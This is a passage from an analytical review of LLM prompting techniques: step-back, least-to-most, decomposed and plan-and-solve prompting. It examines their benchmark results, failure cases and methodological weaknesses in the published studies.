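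The MuSiQue result may reflect decomposition rather than abstraction. One exemplar asks what year saw the creation of the region that contains Hertfordshire, and its step-back question asks which region Hertfordshire is in. This is the first of two subproblems, not a broader question, so the exemplar demonstrates decomposition. Three of the other four exemplars do the same, while the remaining one broadens a question about Jan Šindel's country of birth into one about his personal history. One StrategyQA exemplar asks whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal, and its step-back question is identical to the original.

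The SituatedQA exemplars broaden the question more carefully. They change "when was the last time" to "which years" but keep the cut-off date. The model gets a list of years to choose from, and the search can still use the date.

### Step-back queries in later retrieval systems

Engineers have since adopted the idea as a standard component. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the ways to transform a query before searching. In its example, the original question is "What is the boiling point of ethanol at 2 atm?" and the step-back question is "What factors affect the boiling point of liquids?"

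The boiling-point example is less favourable to the method than Leopold's. Her education history includes the school she attended in 1954, so a passage that answers the broad question also answers the narrow one. A passage on the factors that affect boiling points would explain that higher pressure raises them, but it probably wouldn't give the figure for ethanol. The search with the original question would have to find that figure, and the general passage might only take up room in the prompt. A step-back query should help most when the broad answer contains the narrow one, as when the broad answer is a list of someone's jobs, spouses or football clubs.

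Results are poor on science questions, which are more like the ethanol case. Oh and colleagues combined step-back prompting with retrieval from Wikipedia, using a general principle as the query for each subquestion. On GPQA it scored 43.4%, one point less than without retrieval, while retrieval raised the score of an ordinary chain of thought by 3.5 points to 46.0%. Across their seven tests, step-back prompting with retrieval beat a chain of thought with retrieval on three, lost on three and tied on one. They suggest that a search can return superficially related or distracting text instead of the principles needed for the reasoning. Their own method, RAISE, writes a query for each step that spells out the reasoning behind it, and scored 51.0% on GPQA. RAISE also differs from the step-back baseline in other ways, so its queries are only one possible reason for the higher score.

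Riaz, Riloff and Surdeanu (2025) provide the most direct test of a step-back query in *Say Less, Mean More*. Their system fetches passages with the original question and then highlights the sentences that seem most useful. They ran it with and without a step-back question to guide the highlighting, on three datasets and five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | PubHealth | PopQA |
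|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | +0.1 | +5.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama2-7B | +0.5 | +3.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| AMD-OLMo-1B | 0.0 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The table shows the change in percentage points from adding the step-back question. Ten of the fifteen changes are positive, but the median is 0.1 points. The two large gains are both for older models on PubHealth, a set of claims to verify, where the newer Qwen model lost a point. These results concern the choice of sentences within passages already fetched, so they don't rule out a larger benefit at the search stage, like the one found on TimeQA.

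Larger studies of retrieval systems treat step-back queries as one option among many. In *RAGSmith*, Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for good configurations among 46,080 possible ones, in six subjects from mathematics to law. Searching by similarity of meaning and having the model revise its answer at the end helped in every subject, but the best way to expand the query depended on the subject.

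Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested 450 configurations and found that the way a system rewrites its queries had little effect on whether it ranked the right documents highly, but much more on whether the passages supported the final answer. The effect also depended on the rest of the system. When the model drafted answers and then verified them, splitting the question into subquestions did 4.7 points better than expected from the components' separate effects, and query expansion did 4.1 points worse. Levy and colleagues suspect that broader queries bring in overlapping or competing evidence. The experiment used only 43 different questions, so the figures are rough.

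HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), a related technique, shows the same trade-off more clearly. The model drafts an imaginary answer, and the software searches with that text. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which describes an AI system for astrophysics research, compared HyDE with searching by the plain question. HyDE helped gather papers when a question needed several, but when the answer was in a single paper, it found no more of the right candidates and ranked the target paper lower. The developers kept the plain question for searching individual passages. They suggest that the imaginary answers read like abstracts, while the passages contain specific observations and measurements.

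Song and Zheng (2024), in *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models*, advise against abstraction when the documents state the answer explicitly, and recommend it for questions that require inference from several sources. Whether TimeQA is a counterexample depends largely on what counts as explicit, because its questions ask for single facts from Wikipedia but can still require inference. For example, a biography may state that Leopold received a Yale doctorate in 1955, but a reader still has to infer where she was the previous autumn.

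Some recent systems train a model to write its search queries instead of relying on a prompt. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) found that adding query expansion to a search agent lowered its performance without training, but raised it substantially once the agent was trained with reinforcement learning. About 63% of the trained agent's queries reworded the question, and the other 37% changed or extended its meaning. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) found that a trained agent restricted to broader, concept-level queries did worse than one that could also reword the question or split it up.

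## How does least-to-most prompting solve problems harder than its examples?

Zhou and colleagues developed least-to-most prompting because chain-of-thought prompting often fails when the test problems need more steps than the exemplars. They took the name from a teaching technique in which a student learns a skill through a progressive sequence of prompts.

The method has two stages, each with its own few-shot prompt. In the first, the model sees exemplars of problems broken into subproblems, followed by the new problem, and writes a list of subproblems s₁, s₂, …, sₙ₋₁. The software adds the original question to the end of the list as sₙ. In the second stage, the model sees a different set of exemplars, E, which show how to solve subproblems, and works through the list in order. Each prompt includes every subproblem solved so far and its answer, so the model draws its k-th answer from

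p(aₖ | E, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ)

The last answer, aₙ, is the answer to the original question. The model writes the whole list of subproblems before solving any of them, and does not revise the list afterwards.

### A base case and a recursive step

The simplest test was last-letter concatenation, in which the model must join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The model splits the problem into progressively longer lists. For "think, machine, learning, reasoning", it first solves "think, machine", then "think, machine, learning", then all four words. A prompt with one two-word example and one three-word example was enough for a model to break up lists of up to 12 words without a mistake.

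The second-stage prompt also has two exemplars. One is a base case, where the answer to "think, machine" joins the words' last letters, k and e. The other is a recursive step, where the answer to "think, machine, learning" starts from the fact that "think, machine" gives "ke" and then adds the g from "learning" to get "keg". This step works for a list of any length, because each list adds one word to the list before it. The chain-of-thought prompt used for comparison has the same two lists, but its answer for the longer one starts from scratch.

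The researchers ran both prompts on 500 lists of each length with code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Words in the list | Least-to-most | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.0 | 84.2 |
| 6 | 88.4 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 83.0 | 50.2 |
| 10 | 76.4 | 39.8 |
| 12 | 74.0 | 31.8 |

Exemplars with answers but no reasoning scored zero at every length.

Going from 4 words to 12 adds eight words. If accuracy shrinks by the same factor with each one, that factor is

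least-to-most: (74.0 / 94.0)^(1/8) ≈ 0.97
chain of thought: (31.8 / 84.2)^(1/8) ≈ 0.89

Each added word therefore reduces accuracy by about 3% of its current value with least-to-most prompting and about 11% with chain-of-thought prompting. These constant rates also predict the scores at 6, 8 and 10 words to within about 3 points. This is roughly what we would expect if, within each method, every extra word added the same small risk of a mistake, and that risk was smaller for least-to-most.

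The published failures suggest why the risks differ. In all five chain-of-thought examples, the model found every last letter correctly but made mistakes when joining them all at once, such as turning n, e, s and n into "ness". Least-to-most prompting adds one letter at a time, which is easier but can still go wrong. In 19 of the 20 failures the researchers sampled from 12-word lists, the model dropped or added a letter. Such mistakes also carry forward. In one case, the model joined "yett" and "r" into "yettar", and the extra "a" stayed in every later answer.

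Giving the chain-of-thought prompt more exemplars helped only a little. With eight, it reached 38.4% accuracy on 12-word lists, although it was more than four times as long as the two-exemplar least-to-most prompt. Zhou and colleagues did not test a chain of thought that keeps a running result ("ke", then "keg") in a single reply. Comparing that with least-to-most prompting would show how much of the gain comes from building on earlier answers and how much from making separate calls to the model.

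Recursion also needs a model that can do the individual steps. With least-to-most prompting, the older code-davinci-001 got 19.6% of four-word lists right and almost none of the 12-word lists.

### From a command to 25 actions

SCAN is a set of artificial commands, such as "run left and walk", that a model must translate into sequences of actions. In its length split, the test sequences are longer than the training sequences, which causes many neural networks trained on it to fail.

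One of the eight exemplars in Zhou and colleagues' decomposition prompt is "look around right thrice and walk". It splits the command at "and", then builds up the first half from "look right" to "look around right" to "look around right thrice". The second half is just "walk". The second-stage prompt has 14 exemplars that show how to translate commands. Following them gives these translations:

| Subproblem | Translation |
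|---|---|
| look right | TURN_RIGHT + LOOK |
| look around right | (TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) × 4 |
| look around right thrice | (TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) × 4 × 3 |
| walk | WALK |
| look around right thrice and walk | (TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) × 4 × 3 + WALK |

"Around" means turning and acting four times, to make a full circle. A script expands the last line into 25 actions, made up of twelve pairs of turning and looking followed by one walk. The model never has to apply more than one new rule at a time.

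On the length split, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. The chain-of-thought prompt included the same 14 exemplars but no decomposition, so the exemplars alone were not enough. Most of the published chain-of-thought failures involve "around". For example, the model translated "run around left thrice" as (TURN_LEFT + RUN) × 3, losing the factor of 4. With least-to-most prompting, the model has already written that factor before it reaches "thrice".

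The older code-davinci-001 made the same mistake when its decomposition left out a step. For "run around left twice" it listed "run left" and the full phrase but skipped "run around left", and then repeated the action twice instead of eight times. In another command it skipped "jump around left" but still translated "jump around left twice" correctly. So a missing subproblem can cause a wrong answer, but the model can sometimes succeed without it. Seven of the 20 code-davinci-001 failures sampled involved a faulty decomposition. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't show how often an omission leads to a wrong answer. A controlled test would measure this by deleting a step from correct decompositions.

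The 99.7% accuracy is impressive, but the researchers wrote the 14 exemplars to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. They contrast these 14 with the more than 15,000 examples used to train specialised systems, but the comparison is uneven. People who knew the grammar chose the exemplars and explained each one step by step, and the count of 14 leaves out eight decomposition exemplars. A system trained on the 15,000 examples has to work out the rules from pairs of commands and actions. The SCAN result shows that a model can apply a complete set of rules to longer commands than it has seen, but not that it can discover such rules.

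### Word problems and passages

For GSM8K, the researchers merged the two stages into one prompt, with the two-step problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples as the only exemplar. This prompt reached 62.39% overall accuracy, compared with 60.87% for chain-of-thought prompting with the same exemplar.

| Steps needed | Problems | Least-to-most (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Difference in correct answers |
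|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 74.53 | 76.68 | −7 |
| 3 | 370 | 68.91 | 67.29 | +6 |
| 4 | 298 | 59.73 | 59.39 | +1 |
| 5 or more | 325 | 45.23 | 39.07 | +20 |
| All | 1,319 | 62.39 | 60.87 | +20 |

Zhou and colleagues give only percentages, but the problem counts in the table match them and add up to the full test set. Least-to-most prompting did slightly worse on problems as short as its exemplar and better on the longest ones, as its inventors would predict. The evidence is weak, because the 20 extra correct answers on the longest problems amount to about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

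Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers collected the answers. After the least-to-most solution, they asked the model for the final answer in a second request, but they describe no such request for chain-of-thought prompting. In *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), adding a second call just to extract the answer from a finished chain of thought raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 50.6%. Long solutions probably offer more chances to misread the answer.

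The advantage disappeared when Zhou and colleagues used better prompts, with several exemplars from GSM8K's training set. Least-to-most then scored 68.01% and chain of thought 68.61%. They point out that most test problems no longer needed more steps than the exemplars, so the method had little opportunity to help by generalizing to longer problems.

An earlier version of this comparison favoured least-to-most prompting because one of the four chain-of-thought exemplars contained a mistake. The question asked for a customer's change from $20, but the exemplar stopped a step early and gave the bill of $17 as the answer. With that exemplar, chain of thought scored 62.77%, more than 5 points below least-to-most, and correcting it closed the gap. Unlike the wrong formula in the step-back exemplar, this error was in the answer itself, and it led the model to stop too soon.

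Least-to-most prompting did much better than chain-of-thought prompting on DROP, a set of questions about numbers in short passages. It scored 73.42% against 59.56% on questions about American football, and 82.45% against 74.77% on the other passages. Both methods used three exemplars for solving, but least-to-most prompting used another five or six for decomposition. The researchers attribute the gain to how easily the questions break up. For example, to work out how many more Mormons than Muslims there were, the model only has to find two numbers and subtract. With chain-of-thought prompting, it mistook the number of Jewish adherents, 25,000, for the number of Muslims. With least-to-most prompting, it looked up each group separately and found the right figure, 12,000.

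Even a correct series of subanswers may not show how the model got them. To find out when Christian Widers married James Peele, the model quoted a sentence with no date in it, about her later marriage to someone else, and then gave the right year, 1580. It did the same for the year of her death. The final subtraction used both and was correct, but the model can't have found the years in the sentences it quoted.

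### Who does the decomposing?

Zhou and colleagues write that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed with least-to-most prompting if a person wrote the decomposition by hand. They do not find this surprising, since anyone who can break a problem into simpler ones they can solve has "essentially solved the original problem".

This is a substantial concession, since the paper's title says the method enables complex reasoning. In the notation used earlier, it means that p(a | q, z) is high once the list z is right, and that the hard part is p(z | q), the chance of writing the right list. For last letters and SCAN, people had already worked out how to break the problems down and had shown the method in the exemplars. The model had to find useful subproblems by itself on GSM8K, where the gain was 1.5 points with one exemplar and nothing with several.

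The researchers don't say how many failed problems they fixed with handmade lists of subquestions, and a list written by someone who knows the solution can reveal much of it. In the apple problem, the subquestion "How many apples does Anna have?" shows which quantity to calculate first. Part of the success of handmade lists is therefore due to the people who wrote them.

Solving the subproblems is sometimes a bigger obstacle than finding them. In a sample of 20 failures on DROP, the model decomposed the problem badly in four and solved a subproblem wrongly in 13. In the other three, the model's answer was correct and the answer key was wrong. PaLM-2L's physics errors with step-back prompting followed the same pattern.

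Zhou and colleagues also found that decomposition prompts don't carry over well between domains. A prompt about arithmetic did not enable the model to break down "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which calls for subquestions about when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. A model that had acquired a general skill of decomposition should not need a new prompt for this. It therefore seems more accurate to make the narrower claim that the model learned a procedure from the exemplars, and could repeat it more times than they showed, than to say that the method elicits reasoning. This is still a real achievement, because chain-of-thought prompts failed at it, and there is some sign of the same effect on the longest GSM8K problems even without a ready-made procedure.

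### Choosing the next question later

Several related methods let the model choose its next subquestion after seeing the previous answer. One of them, Khot and colleagues' decomposed prompting, also gives each kind of subtask its own prompt and exemplars, or hands it to other software such as a search engine. They tested it on a harder letter task, joining the letters at a given position in each word. The model, text-davinci-002, struggled to pick out a letter by its position, so they split that step into numbering the letters and choosing one. Accuracy stayed near 100% on longer lists, where chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting did worse.

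They also wrote a chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out all the same steps in one reply, and it did worse too. This is close to the comparison missing from the last-letter experiment, and it suggests that separate calls help in themselves. But the separate prompts also had their own exemplars, which may explain part of the improvement.

In successive prompting (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), the model alternates between generating one simple question and answering it. To find out who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football game, the model first lists the field goals, then picks the longest, 42 yards, and then identifies who kicked it. The third question depends on the second answer, so the model could not have written it in that form at the start. On DROP, the small model GPT-J reached an F1 score of 29.9 with successive prompting, compared with 27.6 with chain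 of thought. Passing the arithmetic to a calculator raised the score to 31.9, so nearly half of the total gain over chain of thought came from the calculator.

Self-ask, from Press and colleagues (2022), has the model write and answer follow-up questions before giving a final answer. The same researchers described a "compositionality gap", the share of cases in which a model can answer both halves of a two-part question but not the whole. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that newer models, including ones from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, also have this gap. In one of its tasks, a model may correctly name a park's country and that country's capital, but still give the wrong capital when asked about the park. Decomposition should help in these cases because the model already has the facts.

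### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Reason from Future*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used least-to-most prompting as a baseline for a method that reasons backwards from the goal. With Meta's Llama3-8B, least-to-most prompting beat chain-of-thought prompting on all six of their tests.

| Test | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 79.5 |
| SVAMP | 80.5 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv | 82.3 | 84.4 |
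| MATH-500 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| LogiQA | 41.8 | 42.9 |

These gains, measured in a paper introducing a rival method, are more convincing than the original gain on GSM8K. The largest was on SVAMP, whose arithmetic problems take only one or two steps, which is evidence against the idea that the method helps mainly with long problems. The two tests that depend on common sense or logic rather than calculation showed gains of about a point.

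Xu and colleagues object that subproblems fixed at the start may be wrong or insufficient, because the model writes them without the information it will gain as it works. They did not test this directly. Their method, which keeps choosing new subgoals, scored higher than least-to-most on every test, but it also differs in other ways. The skipped steps on SCAN are better evidence for the objection, though they come from only a few examples and an old model.

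In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided bad decompositions by checking by hand the list of subquestions for each of 1,433 factual questions from six datasets. For example, the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital is split into finding the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of these. Nine models answered from memory, either directly, with the whole list in one prompt, or one subquestion at a time. The table gives unweighted averages over the six datasets for six of the models, with changes in percentage points.

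| Model | Direct accuracy (%) | Whole list | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9 | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The smaller models became much more accurate, while the three commercial models from 2025 gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already internalised the necessary chains of reasoning. But the large gains may come partly from the exemplars or from writing out any reasoning at all, because the whole-list prompt also included a few exemplars and the direct prompt asked for an answer without intermediate steps. A chain-of-thought baseline would have helped to separate these effects.

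In the last column, unlike in ordinary least-to-most prompting, the model is never given the original question, only the current subquestion with earlier answers filled in. It therefore has to rely on the decomposition, and GPT-5.1 did worse this way on five of the six datasets. On MuSiQue its accuracy fell by 7.8 points, whereas it rose by 0.4 when the model had the whole list. Errors passed from one step to the next may explain some of the loss. Madhwal and colleagues propose that decomposition can also hurt when the model had reached the right answer by a shortcut, without the intermediate facts. In one of their examples, a model answered correctly when asked directly but could not supply those facts.

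Correct subquestions can't supply facts that a model doesn't have. When the strongest models gave different answers with and without the subquestions, both answers were wrong in 67% of the cases examined by hand. Madhwal and colleagues therefore recommend having the model reply "I don't know" when the two answers conflict.

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write subquestions, without solutions, and gives the subquestions to a second model along with the original problem. The first model's prompt contains a short instruction but no example decompositions, so the model has to learn to decompose problems through training.

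## What does asking for a plan add to thinking step by step?

Least-to-most prompting needs hand-written exemplars for each kind of problem. Wang and colleagues wanted a method that needs none, so they replaced the zero-shot prompt "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem ..." They call this plan-and-solve (PS) prompting.

A longer version, PS+, also tells the model to extract the relevant variables and their values, calculate intermediate variables, pay attention to calculation and common sense, and show the answer.

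Wang and colleagues give an example about a dance class of 20 students, in which 20% enrolled in contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students enrolled in jazz, and the rest enrolled in hip-hop. The problem asks what percentage of the class enrolled in hip-hop. Prompted with "Let's think step by step", the model correctly found that 80% of the class was left after contemporary dance. It then took the jazz dancers to be 25% of the whole class and answered 55%.

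With PS, the model first wrote a three-step plan: find how many students took contemporary dance or jazz, find how many took hip-hop, and turn that into a percentage. It then counted 4 students in contemporary dance and 4 in jazz, a quarter of the remaining 16. That left 12 of the 20 students in hip-hop, or 60%, which is correct.

This plan doesn't mention the remaining students, the part that the step-by-step answer got wrong. It may have helped by making the model work with numbers of students instead of percentages, since a quarter of 16 students is hard to confuse with a quarter of the class. The PS+ reply to the same problem first lists the given numbers, then makes a five-step plan that includes finding how many students remain after contemporary dance. It also arrives at 60%.

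A second call then extracts the answer with a prompt that ends "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", as in Kojima and colleagues' two-stage procedure. Both methods use this call, so the comparison avoids the imbalance that may have favoured least-to-most prompting on GSM8K.

### Results on ten datasets

The table shows the percentage accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with greedy decoding, on six sets of arithmetic problems. The last column gives results for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with eight worked examples, or four on AQuA (also called AQUA-RAT).

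| Dataset | Problems | Step by step | PS | PS+ | Chain of thought with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| AddSub | 395 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| AQuA | 254 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| SingleEq | 508 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Average | | 70.4 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

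Without any exemplars, PS+ beat "Let's think step by step" on every dataset and came within a point of the few-shot average. On commonsense questions, it raised accuracy from 65.2% to 71.9% on CommonsenseQA and from 63.8% to 65.4% on StrategyQA, though few-shot prompts did better on both. On symbolic tasks, it raised accuracy from 64.8% to 75.2% on joining the last letters of words and from 96.8% to 99.6% on tracking whether a coin is heads up after several people may have flipped it.

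### The plan and the other instructions

PS alone accounts for 2.5 points of the 6.3-point average gain in arithmetic. Adding the instructions about variables, intermediate results and careful calculation accounts for the other 3.8 points, about 60% of the total.

Wang and colleagues also tried some of these instructions without a plan.

| Instruction | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 56.4 | 69.9 |
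| Extract variables, then solve step by step | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| Extract variables, calculate intermediate ones, then solve step by step | 54.8 | 70.8 |
| Make a plan and carry it out (PS) | 58.2 | 72.0 |
| All of these, with care in calculation (PS+) | 59.3 | 75.7 |

On GSM8K, extracting variables without a plan lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. This is about three standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so the effect is probably real. The researchers attribute it to the lack of an instruction to make and complete a plan. But "Let's think step by step" has no such instruction either, and it scored higher. Perhaps listing the numbers encourages the model to start calculating before it has worked out how the numbers relate.

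Asking for a plan may help more in combination with other instructions than by itself. On GSM8K, replacing "Let's think step by step" with a request for a plan adds 1.8 points. Adding that request to a prompt that already asks for variables and intermediate results adds 4.5 points, but that change also adds a reminder to calculate carefully. The gains on SVAMP are similar, at 2.1 and 4.9 points. A full experiment would test every combination of instructions, including the reminder without a plan.

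### Missing steps and misread questions

Wang and colleagues introduced the plan to stop the model from skipping steps. To test whether it did, they classified the wrong answers that each prompt produced on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Error | Step by step | PS | PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Calculation | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Misunderstanding | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| All | 46 | 43 | 39 |

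The changes are small but in the expected direction. With PS+, five fewer problems had missing steps and two fewer had calculation errors, differences that could easily be chance in a sample of 100. The number of misunderstandings hardly changed, so their share of the errors rose from 59% with "Let's think step by step" to 69% with PS+. Even if PS+ had eliminated every missing step and calculation error, its accuracy on this sample would have been only 73%.

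A plan can't correct a misreading of the question, because the model bases the plan on that misreading. Suppose the model reads the dance problem as saying that 25% of the whole class took jazz. It could then plan to subtract both percentages from 100%, skip no steps, calculate correctly and still get the wrong answer, 55%.

In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also report that the presence of a plan in the PS+ replies had a correlation of −0.83 with missing steps, −0.02 with calculation errors and +0.70 with misunderstandings. If they calculated these correlations over the 39 wrong answers, only one set of counts fits the figures.

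| Error | Reply had a plan | Reply had no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 1 | 6 |
| Calculation | 4 | 1 |
| Misunderstanding | 27 | 0 |

Every reply based on a misunderstanding of the question contained a plan, but this doesn't mean that plans cause misunderstandings. Each wrong answer has only one error type, so if missing steps are rare among replies with plans, the other types must make up a larger share of those replies' errors.

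Six of the seven replies with a missing step had no plan, which is the paper's best evidence that planning prevents skipped steps. But the model may have written less on those problems, leaving out both the plan and some of the steps. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by removing the plan from a reply and having the model continue without it.

Other researchers have tried to improve how the model reads the problem. In *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model state the core question, then list the information relevant to it, and only then solve the problem. In a manual count on a sample of 300 GSM8K problems, misunderstandings by GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 64 to 39. The sample probably exaggerates the benefit, because accuracy rose by about 13 points on it but by only 3.4 points on the full test set, from 78.9% to 82.3%.

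*Can LLMs Solve longer Math Word Problems Better?* (2024) found that a new prompt and additional training both improved models' reasoning but did little for their understanding of long problems. Models trained to plan also misread problems. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, attribute a large fraction of these models' errors to not understanding what to solve.

A plan from a stronger model can help much more. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write calculation-free plans for GSM8K problems, then gave weaker models the plans along with the questions. Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 52.4%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 77.3% to 89.2%. These plans reflected GPT-4's understanding of the question, which a weaker model's own plan would lack.

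Qiu and colleagues also estimated how well each model would do if it made only calculation errors. If a model gets each calculation right with probability p, it gets a problem with n calculations right with probability at most pⁿ. For Llama2-7B, this limit averages 58.3% over GSM8K, and GPT-4's plans brought the model most of the way there. They conclude that deciding what to do is the main bottleneck for weaker models, and they then trained models to write better plans.

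### Writing a plan and following it

Wang and colleagues checked 100 replies to the PS prompt and found a plan in 90 of them. They take this as a sign of strong planning abilities. The result shows that the model usually produces a plan when asked, but not that it uses the plan.

Some of the published replies suggest that the model doesn't always follow its plan. In one, a cafeteria has ordered 42 red apples and 7 green ones, and only 9 students want fruit. The plan is to subtract the total number of apples from the number of students, which would give 9 − 49 = −40. The model instead calculated 49 − 9 = 40, the right answer. The plan may just have been carelessly worded, but the model did not follow it as written.

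In two published coin problems, the "plan" only repeats the question's statement that no one flips the coin. In one of them, the model then answers that the coin is still heads up before explaining why. When asked whether the Mona Lisa is in the same museum as the Venus de Milo, the model writes that both are in the Louvre before it plans to identify and compare their locations, so the plan has little to add.

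Neither of the published CommonsenseQA replies contains a plan. One question asks for a place with a bench nestled in trees, and the PS+ prompt included an instruction to extract variables and numerals from it. The model restated the question and the options, then chose the state park. If many replies on that dataset also lack a plan, the 6.7-point gain there must come partly from something other than planning, such as restating the question.

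### Choosing the wording on the test questions

Wang and colleagues tried several wordings of the PS+ prompt on each dataset and used the most accurate one in their main results, so the prompt varies between datasets. Their appendix lists the wordings and the accuracy of each. They compared the wordings on the same problems they used to report the results. This makes PS+ look better than it is, because the highest of several scores is likely to have benefited from chance. The baseline, "Let's think step by step", did not have this advantage because it had only one wording.

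On AQuA, three similar PS+ wordings scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%. The lowest-scoring prompt told the model to "devise a plan" and twice to work carefully, while the best told it to "make a complete plan". The gap between them is eight problems out of 254, about one standard error (3.1 points). If three prompts were equally good and their scores varied independently by that much, the best of them would on average exceed its true accuracy by

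0.85 × 3.1 ≈ 2.6 points

The real bias is probably smaller, since all three prompts faced the same problems and their scores would tend to rise and fall together.

Two wordings tested on both MultiArith and AddSub show that these differences may mean little. Changing "devise a plan" to "devise a complete plan", and "numeral calculation" to "numerical calculation", raised accuracy on MultiArith from 88.3% to 91.8% but lowered it on AddSub from 92.2% to 87.8%. There is no obvious reason why asking for a complete plan should help with one set of simple arithmetic problems and hurt with the other.

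The effect of selection can also be estimated from the appendix, where one PS+ wording appears for every arithmetic dataset except AQuA. Averaged over those five datasets, it scores 81.9%, compared with 82.7% for the best wordings, 78.9% for PS and 76.7% for the baseline, "Let's think step by step". Using only this wording would reduce the gain over the baseline from 6.0 points to 5.2. Selection therefore doesn't explain most of the gain on this model, but it makes differences of a point or two unreliable, including the 1.1-point difference between PS and PS+ on GSM8K.

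Selection had a much larger effect on the coin problems. The first wording, a general request for a complete plan, scored 70.6%, compared with 96.8% for "Let's think step by step". Later wordings told the model to work out at every step whether the person flips the coin and which side is up, and the best of these scored 99.6%. Those instructions contain a solution method that people wrote for this task. On StrategyQA, a bare request for a plan also scored below the baseline, 61.5% against 63.8%. Asking for a plan can evidently lower a model's score, which the main results don't show.

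The name PS+ therefore covers quite different prompts. Wang and colleagues list seven in their published code, including one that says only "Let's devise a plan and solve the problem step by step". *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) adds to the confusion by using a PS+ wording as its baseline but calling it "Plan and Solve".

Testing many prompts is reasonable if the final score comes from new problems. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) pointed out that a truly zero-shot setting has no labelled examples for tuning a prompt. In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) used training problems to select model-generated prompts and separate problems to test them. They also ran PS and PS+ on PaLM-2L. The extra instructions in PS+ raised average accuracy on the six arithmetic datasets by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.8 in the original results, and lowered accuracy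 on MultiArith from 97.7% to 92.5%.

The best zero-shot prompt that Fernando and colleagues found for GSM8K was essentially the word "SOLUTION". It scored 83.9%, compared with 59.0% for PS and 60.5% for PS+. The PS and PS+ scores are suspiciously low, since Zheng and colleagues got 75.8% from PaLM-2L by asking the questions directly, so something in the setup may have put PS at a disadvantage. Zhong and colleagues compared PS+ with "Let's think step by step" on the same six datasets, and PS+ scored on average only 0.3 points higher with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.8 points higher with GPT-4.

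Wang and colleagues also compared the prompts by majority vote over ten solutions per problem, which removes some of the random mistakes in individual solutions. On GSM8K, PS+ scored 73.7% and "Let's think step by step" 70.7%, a lead of 3.0 points, about the same as with single answers. On SVAMP, the lead fell from 5.8 points to 2.7. Voting raised the score of "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K by 14.3 points, far more than changing the prompt did, but it required generating ten solutions instead of one.

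## Why would stating a principle first improve the answer?

Step-back prompting could raise accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the principle. When PaLM-2L wrote PV = nRT before working out the pressure of the gas, several things changed at once. Writing the law first could make related knowledge more likely to appear in the text that followed (recall). It also pointed the model to a method before it could pick a worse one based on the numbers (strategy choice). The model could reach the answer in several small steps instead of one large one (shorter inferences), and it ran once more for each extra token it wrote before answering (more computation). The prompt was also longer and more careful, which might have helped regardless of what the model wrote (instruction effects).

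More than one of these explanations could be right, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Recall | Relevant facts help more than meaningless text of the same length, and false facts do harm |
| Strategy choice | A good plan helps even if it contains no facts or results |
| Shorter inferences | Gains are largest on problems with many dependent steps |
| More computation | Meaningless text of the same length helps just as much |
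| Instruction effects | The request helps even if the model writes the principle after its answer |

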